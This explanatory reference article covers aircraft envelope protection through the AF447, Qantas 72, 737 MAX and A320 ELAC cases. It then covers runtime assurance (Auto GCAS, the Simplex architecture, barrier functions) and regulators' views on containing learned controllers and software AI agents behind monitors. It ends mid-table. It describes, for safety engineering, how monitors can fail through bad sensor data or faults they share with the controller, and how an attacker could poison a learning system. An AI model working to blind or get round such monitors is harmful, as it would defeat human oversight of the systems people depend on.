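Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Less than four hours later, it was cruising at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres) with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The probes have heaters, but crystals can arrive faster than the heaters melt them. Such a blockage usually clears within a minute or two. In BEA's worked example, it reduces the indicated airspeed from 272 knots to 97.

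At 2:10:05, the autopilot and then the autothrust disconnected, and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The copilot in the right-hand seat took over and pulled the nose up to 11° within ten seconds. His colleague noticed that they had lost their speed readings, called out "alternate law protections" and asked him several times to descend. He made some nose-down inputs, but the aircraft kept climbing.

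At that height and Mach 0.8, the wing is only about 1.5° below the angle of attack that triggers the stall warning, a margin equivalent to about 40 knots. The aircraft lost about 50 knots in half a minute as it climbed.

The stall warning started to sound continuously at 2:10:51. The copilot set full thrust and kept pulling back on the sidestick. The automatic trim still works in alternate law, so over the next minute it moved the tailplane from 3° to 13° nose-up, where it stayed. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.

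The captain came back at about 2:11:42, just as the stall warning stopped after 54 seconds. The aircraft was still stalled. Its wing was meeting the air at more than 40°, so the probes measured speeds below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treat angle-of-attack readings as invalid and stop the warning. The designers chose this rule to prevent false warnings. About half a minute later, the copilot correctly pushed the nose down, but this made the speeds valid again and restarted the warning. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, and everyone on board died.

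The three speeds on the pilots' displays had agreed again about a minute after the fault, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law. The steering bars added to the confusion. They had disappeared when the speed data was lost, and they return automatically once at least two sources agree, in a mode the crew may not have chosen.

The angle-of-attack sensors still worked when the computers withdrew the stall protection, but the stalling angle depends on Mach number, and the A330's warning threshold falls as Mach rises. A computer using a reading of Mach 0.3 when the aircraft was flying at Mach 0.8 would set the limit too high and act too late. The stall warning deals with this by using the highest valid Mach reading. A protection could do the same, but a false activation would move the elevators rather than only distract the crew.

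Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes had weaknesses. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, they began fitting new ones on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. EASA had reviewed earlier icing events and decided not to require the change, but required it after the accident. BEA issued 41 recommendations, including reviewing how the stall warning behaves at very low measured speeds and considering an angle-of-attack display for pilots.

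### Qantas 72: protection acting on false data

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. Three units supplied its flight computers with speed, angle of attack and other measurements. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), one unit began to send occasional false values, or spikes. Its processor had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, for example by sending altitude as angle of attack. The unit did not mark these values as invalid.

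Two minutes later, the computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the aircraft pitched to 8.4° nose-down and lost 650 feet (200 metres). A weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously, and another 39 were treated in hospital. At least 60 passengers were seated with their seat belts unfastened. The pilots diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia, and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

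The flaw was in how the computers filtered bad readings. Normally, they averaged the angle of attack from units 1 and 2 and used unit 3 as a check. If unit 1 or 2 strayed far from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live readings. A single spike would be over by then, but if another came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers treated it as valid. That reading falsely indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so the computers lowered the nose.

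Airbus had reviewed, tested and simulated the design in 1991 and 1992 without finding this flaw, because its engineers had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. The ATSB found that the flaw had affected a flight path only once in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. It classed the effect as "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. Regulators' guidance allows a hazardous failure about once in 10 million flight hours, so the design met the standard even after the accident. However, a rate based on one event is a rough estimate. Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and later redesigned the algorithm. The unit's manufacturer agreed to improve the self-tests.

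If the computers had used the middle of the three angles, as they do for speed, they would have ignored spikes from one unit. But that method fails when two sensors are wrong together. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet (1,200 metres). The crew eventually switched off some of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law and restored full control. EASA then told A320-family crews to do the same if it happened again. Airbus pilots cannot override a hard limit with the stick, but they can remove it if they know which switches to use.

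### The 737 MAX and reliance on one sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor set off software called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System), which repeatedly moved the tailplane to push the nose down.

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to restore the expected feel of the control column near a stall. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they made the column feel too light to meet certification rules. MCAS was not envelope protection in the strict sense, though many news reports called it an anti-stall system, because it had no limit to enforce and did not refuse any command from the pilot. It moved the tailplane by a set amount, and pilots could oppose it with the column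 or the trim switches, or cut the power to the trim motor. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and it assumed in its safety analysis that crews would respond to an unwanted activation within seconds.

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. The number of sensors a computer uses determines what it can do when one is faulty.

| Sensors used | What the computers can do | How it can still go wrong |
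|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing, because there is no reading to compare | The 737 MAX crashes |
| Two | Notice a disagreement and switch the function off | The crew loses the function, even if one sensor is right |
| Three | Outvote one bad sensor | Ice on several probes (Air France 447), two frozen sensors (Bilbao), badly timed spikes (Qantas 72) |

Regulators grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts down if they disagree by 5.5° or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack is high, and the pilot can always overpower it with the control column. Shutting it down is reasonable because the MAX flies safely without it. A function the aircraft depends on would need at least a third sensor.

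### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost only about 100 feet (30 metres), but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries, according to the NTSB preliminary report summarised in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

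Investigators soon focused on the two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and likely happened while control was switching between ELACs. JetBlue told the FAA that the second ELAC was faulty.

On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines that solar flares could corrupt data in one ELAC model, the ELAC B, when it ran software version L104. Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) describes the worst case as an elevator movement strong enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA made this mandatory the same day, allowing up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base.

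The order affected about 6,000 aircraft, around half the world's A320 family. Industry sources told RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, that about two-thirds needed only a short software change. Aircraft that could not load the software needed replacement computers. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States, of which about 550 needed the fix. The agency estimated that each would take three hours' work, costing $255 plus any parts. Fewer than 100 of the 6,000 aircraft still needed work when FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* appeared.

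According to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, Airbus had designed the update to protect against loss of control in flight. EASA also attributes the weakness to a software update. An engineer writing in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a thread on a system safety mailing list, guessed that the programmers had added a function without protecting its data against radiation. Standard protections include storing critical values in triplicate and adding codes that reveal a changed bit. The guess is consistent with the fix, since restoring the old software on the same hardware was enough.

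The solar radiation explanation is still unproven. FlightGlobal reported at the time of the grounding that investigators had reached no firm conclusions. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed airlines to fit other approved ELACs, but it described the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". Nobody has published evidence that one of the protections commanded the pitch-down. In the Qantas case, ATSB also considered whether a high-energy particle had struck the faulty unit, but did not have enough evidence to decide.

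Regulators grounded the A320s on a suspicion after one flight with minor injuries, whereas the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. Grounding the A320s was easier because airlines could return to a tested earlier software version within hours. Boeing had no earlier version of the MAX without MCAS.

### Crews who rely on the protections

Losing envelope protection did not by itself cause the crash of Flight 447. Crews on other A330s and A340s had lost their airspeed readings to ice in cruise and kept control until the readings returned. FLYING, an American aviation magazine, interprets BEA's findings as almost entirely about training and expectations, although the crash is often cited as proof that automation had weakened the pilots' skills.

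All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous eight months, but the BEA found that the two copilots had not been trained to do this, or to fly by hand, at high altitude. The right-hand copilot had flown for Air France since 2004, always on Airbus fly-by-wire types. The airline's A320 course that year did not include the unreliable-airspeed exercise.

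It is much harder to show that the pilot pulled back because he thought the aircraft could not stall, since his colleague had already called out alternate law. BEA notes that pilots learn to fear flying too fast at altitude, even though drag makes a modern airliner extremely unlikely to exceed the speeds at which tests have shown it to be free of flutter. Without a reliable speed reading, he might therefore have raised the nose to slow down. He may also have been following the stall drill of the time, which airlines taught at low altitude, with an emphasis on full thrust and maintaining height. More than one of these explanations could be true, and we cannot tell from the recordings which mattered most.

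The crash of AirAsia Flight 8501, an A320, in December 2014 makes it less likely that the Air France crew was simply unusual. Indonesian investigators found that a cracked solder joint had caused repeated rudder warnings, and that the crew had apparently cut power to two computers in flight to clear the warnings. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft changed to alternate law. The copilot pulled it into a steep climb to about 38,000 feet, where it stalled, and all 162 people on board died. The airlines and causes differed, but in both crashes the pilot held the stick back through a stall warning.

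Pilots can also expect too much of a protection that is working. At an air show in eastern France in June 1988, the captain of an A320 planned a slow, low pass at the maximum angle of attack, with automatic full thrust disabled. He flew at about 30 feet (9 metres) with the engines near idle and added power too late. The aircraft did not stall, but it sank into the trees beyond the runway, and three of the 136 people on board died.

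Training has changed since Flight 447. In 2010, manufacturers agreed on a new stall drill in which pilots lower the nose before adjusting thrust. A fatal stall near Buffalo, New York, in 2009 was the main reason the FAA adopted a rule in 2013 requiring U.S. airlines to train pilots in full stalls in simulators by 2019. This training required better simulator models, because few simulators had reliable data on how an airliner behaves after it stalls.

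### Weighing these flights against the accidents prevented

Defenders of envelope protection point out that Flights 447 and 8501 stalled after the protections were lost, and that in normal law the computers would have stopped both pilots from stalling. They can also argue that, at the previous generation's recent accident rate, fly-by-wire aircraft would have had about 18 fatal losses of control by now, far more than these two, even allowing for other causes.

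Critics can argue that a protection that disappears when the crew is already in difficulty shares the blame for what follows, because pilots who have always had a limit get little practice at staying within it unaided. On this view, the 390 deaths on the two flights count partly against the design, whichever control law was active at the time. Even then, the protections' benefits clearly outweigh their harms, but there is a stronger case for training pilots to fly without them, which has far smaller drawbacks than removing them.

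The harm is easier to assess when protection acts on false data. Nobody died on the Qantas flight, and the ATSB thought it very unlikely that the same flaw could have had a worse outcome. Airbus could correct the algorithm on every A330 and A340, whereas each new pilot has to be taught to avoid a human error. But a hidden fault in a shared design affects every aircraft that uses it, as the A320 recall showed. The worst result so far has been two 737 MAX crashes from the same cause within five months.

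The most useful evidence would be the number of ordinary flights on which a protection stopped a stall or an overspeed. Flight recorders log these events, and many airlines analyse the recordings for safety, but airlines rarely publish the counts.

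## Automatic ground collision avoidance and runtime assurance: bounding a controller that cannot be verified

Airbus could show that the A320's protections work because its engineers wrote both the control laws and the limits, and could analyse them. Nobody can analyse a human pilot that way, or a neural network, which gets its behaviour from training data instead of rules an engineer wrote. Runtime assurance works around this by letting the unverified controller fly the aircraft. Engineers verify only a simple monitor and a simple emergency manoeuvre, which takes over just before the aircraft leaves its safe envelope. The best-known example is a system that stops F-16 fighters from flying into the ground.

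### The F-16's automatic pull-up

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot fainted over Arizona during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to under 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet (900 metres) above the ground. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce runtime assurance.

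Auto GCAS is meant to prevent crashes in which pilots fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted, become disoriented or fixated on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that such crashes account for 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and gave it three ranked priorities.

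| Priority | Meaning | Sample requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Do no harm | The system must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed its limits or endanger the pilot | It stays off during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very high angle of attack, or when a system it relies on has failed; the pilot can interrupt it |
| Do not interfere | The pilot must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation | It stays off during landing; the pilot can reduce the protection or switch it off |
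| Prevent collisions | The system must steer the aircraft away from the ground | It acts when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and stops once the aircraft will clear it |

Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority because it can protect pilots only if they leave it on. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and during development one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors. A door that reopens for no reason delays people by only a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid crushing a passenger.

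Auto GCAS continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It does not try to predict what the pilot will do. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g. Pilots learn the same manoeuvre in training, so they recognise what the aircraft is doing, and engineers can test one manoeuvre much more thoroughly than a path calculated afresh for each emergency. However, a turn might sometimes clear a hill that a pull-up would not. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft therefore choose among three or more manoeuvres, and a sister system that prevents mid-air collisions chooses among nine.

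The harder decision was how late the system should act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Researchers compared those moments with the last instant at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds before that instant, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then and the takeover would not be a nuisance. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

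Auto GCAS is closer to Boeing's soft limits than to Airbus's hard limits, because the pilot can override it. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller buffers for very low flying, which gives less protection. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the off switch made pilots trust the system more.

### Aircraft saved

Engineers first had the system working in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. According to Shapiro's Air Force magazine article *Point of Recovery*, Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the earlier study had counted accidents without dividing them by flying hours. His corrected figures showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

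The final test programme, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If a system has no failures in n independent trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, which here is one in 560. The tests alone could not show that the system fails only once in a million pull-ups, so the argument for its safety also has to rely on the system's simplicity.

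The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on its F-16s in late 2014. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and Lockheed Martin lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the counts may differ only because one is older. An earlier AFRL article lists 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020, a rate of nearly two aircraft a year.

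Before the system entered service, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 87 F-16s and 69 people had been lost in such crashes since 1979, or between two and three aircraft a year across the whole fleet. The saves are therefore about as frequent as one would expect if the system prevents most of these crashes. AFRL's own estimate is that it can prevent 98 per cent. Counting a save involves some judgement, because investigators must decide that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. After the 2016 incident, the instructor could not tell whether the system or the student had recovered the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording. But there is little doubt that a pilot who has fainted seconds from the ground would have crashed, and the saves are more direct evidence than Airbus's comparison of accident rates.

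The US Navy will also install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported in December that Israel would soon fit the system to its F-16s.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS watches a human, but the design does not depend on who or what is flying. Its general form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered as a way to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. It has three main parts:

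- a primary controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, such as a pilot, a neural network or complicated software;
- a monitor that checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary;
- a fallback, which is a simple controller that keeps the system safe but may abandon the task.

A switch connects the primary controller to the machine until the monitor detects danger, and then connects the fallback. Designers also have to decide when to switch back. If the primary controller regains control as soon as the danger passes, it may steer straight back to the boundary, and the machine will jerk as control alternates between the two controllers. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding the recovery until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

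The main advantage of runtime assurance is that a more complicated primary controller does not require more verification, and engineers do not have to repeat the verification when they change that controller. An aircraft manufacturer that alters its control laws has to show again that they are safe, whereas the developer of a neural network behind a verified monitor could retrain the network every week. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance should increase confidence in a controller that people already have some reason to trust, not replace that trust. A bad controller would trigger the fallback so often that the machine would never finish its task.

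ASTM International's *F3269* was the first standard for this design. It covers unmanned aircraft and allows several fallbacks, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for avoiding a no-fly zone. The 2021 edition also allows monitors that adjust the primary controller's commands without switching it off. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until someone can prove the properties of neural networks directly. Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning, although news reports sometimes describe it as artificial intelligence.

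### Working out when to switch

To see how a designer sets the boundary, suppose an aircraft is sinking at speed v towards flat ground. The fallback takes time t to begin, then gives the aircraft a constant net upward acceleration a.

1. During the delay the aircraft keeps sinking at v, so it loses a height of vt.
2. It then takes a time v ÷ a to stop sinking. Its average sink rate over that time is v ÷ 2, so it loses a further v²/2a.

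The monitor must therefore act while the height is still at least

vt + v²/2a

An aircraft sinking at 100 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and an upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, loses 50 + 250 = 300 metres before it stops descending. If the measured height could be wrong by 30 metres, the threshold has to be 330 metres. The upward acceleration is about twice gravity, so the wings have to produce about 3 g. A 5 g pull would raise the acceleration to roughly 39 metres per second squared and reduce the 300 metres to about 178.

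Speed matters most because it is squared. At 200 metres per second the aircraft needs 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 metres, nearly four times as much.

The buffer must be limited, because a monitor that acts too early breaks the rule against interfering. At a descent rate of 100 metres per second, the 1.5-second criterion equals 150 metres, so a takeover between 300 and 450 metres would count as nuisance-free. Engineers can use those 150 metres to allow for sensor errors, gaps in the terrain map, or the time between the monitor's checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks, so the monitor has to test whether the aircraft will still be recoverable at the next check.

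### Safe sets and barrier functions

Control theorists distinguish the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule, which here means every state in which the aircraft is above the ground. It includes states from which a crash is certain, such as being 100 metres up and sinking at 100 metres per second. The safe set contains only the states from which the fallback can still save the aircraft.

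Ignoring the delay, the margin between the aircraft and the edge of the safe set is

b = height − v²/2a

and the aircraft is in the safe set when b is zero or more. During the recovery, the height falls at a rate of v. The sink rate is also falling, at a rate of a, which makes v²/2a shrink at a rate of v as well. The two changes cancel, so b stays constant, and an aircraft that starts the recovery inside the safe set never leaves it. The set is then called forward invariant. Hobbs and colleagues derive the same formula for a car approaching a wall: a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it is not in the safe set.

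The safe set depends on both the aircraft and the fallback. A stronger pull-up makes the set larger, and without a fallback the set does not exist. Nobody could write a neat formula for the set's boundary for an F-16 over mountains, so Auto GCAS checks each state by simulating the recovery from it. This works for complicated machines because the computer only has to simulate one path, but errors in the starting values matter more the further ahead it simulates.

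A control barrier function uses the same margin b to adjust the controller's commands gradually, with no sudden switch. Its rule is that b may shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. If the constant γ sets how quickly b may shrink, the rule is

rate of change of b ≥ −γb

For the descending aircraft, this becomes a lower limit on the commanded upward acceleration u:

u ≥ a(1 − γb/v)

The table applies it to a sink rate of 100 metres per second, with a = 20 and γ = 0.2 per second.

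| Height (metres) | Margin b (metres) | Lowest upward acceleration allowed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | −10, so the pilot may dive more steeply |
| 750 | 500 | 0, so the descent may not speed up |
| 500 | 250 | 10 |
| 250 | 0 | 20, the full recovery |

The computer then sends the aircraft whichever permitted command is closest to the one the pilot or network gave. The intervention is smooth but starts early. The barrier function forces the aircraft to pull up at 500 metres, while a Simplex switch would not intervene until about 250. A larger γ would delay the intervention and make it more abrupt. Early intervention is a disadvantage for a fighter that has to fly low, but less of one for an airliner or a delivery drone.

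### What the guarantee assumes

The mathematical guarantee of safety holds only if the inputs are right. Each row of the table changes one thing in the earlier example, where the monitor starts the recovery at a measured height of 330 metres.

| What is wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The aircraft stops sinking 30 metres above the ground |
| The true height is 30 metres less than measured | It just touches the ground |
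| The map shows the ground 50 metres too low | It hits the ground at 28 metres per second |
| The sink rate is 110, but the sensor gives 100 | It hits at 33 metres per second |
| The aircraft can manage an acceleration of only 15 | It hits at 40 metres per second |
| The recovery starts a second late | It hits at 53 metres per second |

The monitor first needs to measure the aircraft's state. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at night after its pilot reported that a computer fault had hidden his flight path and altitude. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, and FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes the resulting pressure on the US to deliver the system faster. But a former F-16 instructor, Huang Yang-te, told the Taiwanese news site NOWnews (2026) that Auto GCAS could not have acted if that computer had failed, because it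 uses the computer's data. Engineers can detect many such faults by checking that each component is still sending signals and that its readings are plausible. When they find one, the safest response is usually to switch the protection off, as the A330's computers did on Air France 447.

A self-driving car has the same difficulty with obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Sha, describes a monitor that finds obstacles with a laser scanner and a simple geometric method. The method is guaranteed to find an obstacle at a distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the scanner. Suppose that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The method is then guaranteed to find an obstacle half a metre high only within 30 metres. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 17 metres per second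 (62 kilometres per hour), ignoring any delay. Above that speed, the guarantee does not ensure that the monitor finds such an obstacle in time for the car to stop.

The guarantee also depends on a model of how the aircraft moves. If engineers know that its upward acceleration is between 15 and 20 m/s², they can design for the worst case of 15. The recovery then needs about 383 metres, and the threshold with the sensor error becomes 413 metres. This still meets the 1.5-second criterion, but a few more uncertainties of that size would violate it.

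The fallback also has to work from wherever the monitor hands over control. A car can stop and a small drone can hover, but an aeroplane has to keep moving, so its safe state might be a circle that it can fly until somebody takes over. Two fallbacks can also conflict. An aircraft near both the ground and a no-fly zone may have to pull up before it turns, and enter the zone on the way. One architecture that Hobbs and colleagues describe handles this as a pilot would, by dealing with the most critical danger first. The fallback itself need not be verified if the monitor has already checked and stored a safe path, because the machine can follow that path whenever the fallback fails to produce a new one.

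Neural networks usually run on ordinary operating systems and fast processors, which deliver results with variable delays. A monitor that shares this equipment may finish its calculation too late, so designers need to run the monitor on separate equipment.

### Tests in the air and in the laboratory

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report what they believe is the first use of barrier functions on a full-size aeroplane. The tests used an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for testing autonomous pilots, but a human was at the controls. Over five flights in September 2024, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, load factor and position.

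Their system mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × fallback

The weight λ is almost zero deep inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge. The fallback is a level 180-degree turn, which takes the aircraft away from the boundary without changing its height. In one test, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet (5,700 and 6,900 metres) while the pilot pushed against both limits. In another, it held the aircraft parallel to the edge of a forbidden area for about half a minute while the pilot tried to roll towards it.

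The aircraft passed all 14 test points, with some flaws. The load factor briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The computers had kept the command within the limit, but the real aircraft's response was more complicated than that of the model, which treats the aircraft as a single point with an angle of attack of zero. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth. The system also started to intervene some distance above the floor.

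Some test manoeuvres also made the aircraft lose speed quickly, so Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) similarly criticises an earlier runtime assurance design for aeroplanes, which had no protection against stalling the wing during recovery. A monitor without stall limits can prevent a ground collision and still violate the first priority of Auto GCAS.

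Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used a neural network as the primary controller for two machines, a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright and a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner. The network and a simple controller ran on one chip, which software divided into two isolated computers. One ran the network on an ordinary operating system. The other ran the sensors, the motors, a monitor and the simple controller, and could take over if the network's command was dangerous or late.

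The pendulum's monitor switches to the simple controller before the pendulum leaves the calculated region from which that controller is certain to restore balance. Nobody has a comparable formula for a rover among obstacles, so the rover instead has limits on its speed and its distance from nearby objects. Those limits are a designer's judgement, not a proven safe set. The fallback prevented faults that the networks would have caused in both machines, though these were slow or small machines in a laboratory. The experiment's main contribution is isolating the monitor from the network's operating system, since a monitor on the same system could fail along with the network.

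*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a looser version of the idea. Learned agents set up simulations of the air flowing round an aircraft, and a rules engine checks each important action against fixed limits. On aircraft shapes that were new to the agents, the share of simulations that ran to a stable result rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 attempts. Without the rules, a measure of how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface fell by 13 percentage points. The researchers work for the company that built the system. Because a failed simulation hurts nobody, the figures are evidence that explicit rules can make a learned system more useful, but not that they can contain a dangerous one.

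### What regulators ask of AI components

Aviation's standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is difficult to apply to a neural network, because nobody knows how to calculate its failure rate. Runtime assurance moves the calculation elsewhere. Suppose that a network flies the aircraft to the edge of its envelope once in 1,000 hours. The monitor and fallback then need to fail no more than once in a million attempts:

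(1 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1 in a billion

As with the A320's computers, multiplying the failure probabilities of the network and its monitor is valid only if no single cause can defeat both. An unusual weather pattern that makes the network err and also blinds the monitor's sensors would violate that condition.

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later. An applicant has to define the range of conditions in which the learned component should work and show that the training data cover it. EASA calls this range the operational design domain, and it serves as an operating envelope. The agency accepts that people may never fully understand how a network reaches its results. One remedy it suggests is monitoring the output and switching to a conventional backup, which is the Simplex design.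 In late 2025 EASA proposed more formal specifications along the same lines.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning in use. The first kind fits existing certification reasonably well, because the FAA can approve a fixed version. The roadmap proposes to start with low-risk uses and build up experience. The FAA was similarly cautious with an AI tool for managing airspace that it introduced in September 2026. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

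The nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. It advises developers to weigh how much harm a failure could do against how autonomously the AI operates, and to apply existing nuclear engineering principles to the plant around it. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation had already examined AI in a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology before anyone applies for permission to use it. The pilot, which ended in 2023, covered using AI to assess the condition of plant structures and to control a robot inside a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material), both far removed from controlling a reactor.

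Grosvenor and colleagues report that the US NRC, in a 2024 assessment, expected physics-based models rather than learned ones in roles that matter to safety, and that it anticipates autonomous operation in Part 57, its proposed 2026 rule for microreactors. These positions are compatible if verified software controls the reactor. Grosvenor and colleagues also argue that nuclear, aviation and space authorities now agree on a single pattern, in which a learned component sits behind an independent check and a person can override it. They concede that their sources range from draft rules to research papers and do not amount to one certification system. They also have a reason to see agreement, because their own product follows the pattern.

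Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) come to a similar view about larger models in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. They want general-purpose models in robots and vehicles to describe the surroundings and suggest plans, but not to control the machine directly, and a Simplex layer would sit underneath. It is harder to say whether this design can also contain language-model agents that work only with software, because they have no altitude or sink rate to measure.

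Regulators still have to decide how strictly to keep learned components out of the safety layer. Current safety standards forbid a verified safety layer from using unverifiable information, which makes the layer crude. In earlier versions of the car design that Bansal and colleagues describe, its only response to a missed obstacle was a full stop. They propose two changes. First, the safety layer would send the learned planner the constraint it had broken and let it plan again, stopping the car only if the second plan also failed. This would not weaken safety, because the layer checks both plans. Second, the safety layer could use the learned system's estimate of where the lane markings are. They argue that this is safe when a mistake about lanes cannot affect obstacle detection. A regulator would need to be convinced that lane estimation and obstacle detection are independent, even though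 both use the same sensors.

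## Writing operating limits for an AI agent

Anyone bounding an AI agent that works only with software must choose what to measure and then decide how much of it to allow.

Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, looked at systems that decide too quickly for a person to approve each decision. Some of these systems can have a provably safe envelope. Under one set of rules for self-driving cars, each car must stay far enough behind the car ahead to stop in time even if it brakes as hard as physics allows. If every car obeys, none will collide, but the proof requires engineers to know the system's dynamics completely. A circuit breaker, such as the rule that halts trading when a price moves too far, doesn't require that knowledge, so it gives little assurance that the system is safe before the breaker trips.

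Manheim proposed a middle course, the dynamic safety envelope, in which automated monitors set the limits and people help revise them as conditions change. His example is a system that learns to ban propaganda accounts. An attacker could feed it messages that teach it to ban innocent users. If a monitor detected a sudden change in the messages, it could stop the learning until somebody had reviewed them. Manheim knew of no system that worked this way and called the idea a stop-gap. He added that a regulator or an industry body could set the envelope, instead of the company running the system.

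### A specification for an agent that manages servers

Suppose a company runs its website on 1,000 servers rented from a cloud provider, and an AI agent starts, stops and updates them. Every command goes through a gateway, a small conventional program that can count, hold or refuse commands. The specification below is an illustration made up for this reference, including its numbers. It follows the structure of a US reactor's technical specifications, and the right-hand column gives reasons, as the NRC's Bases do.

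| Part | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
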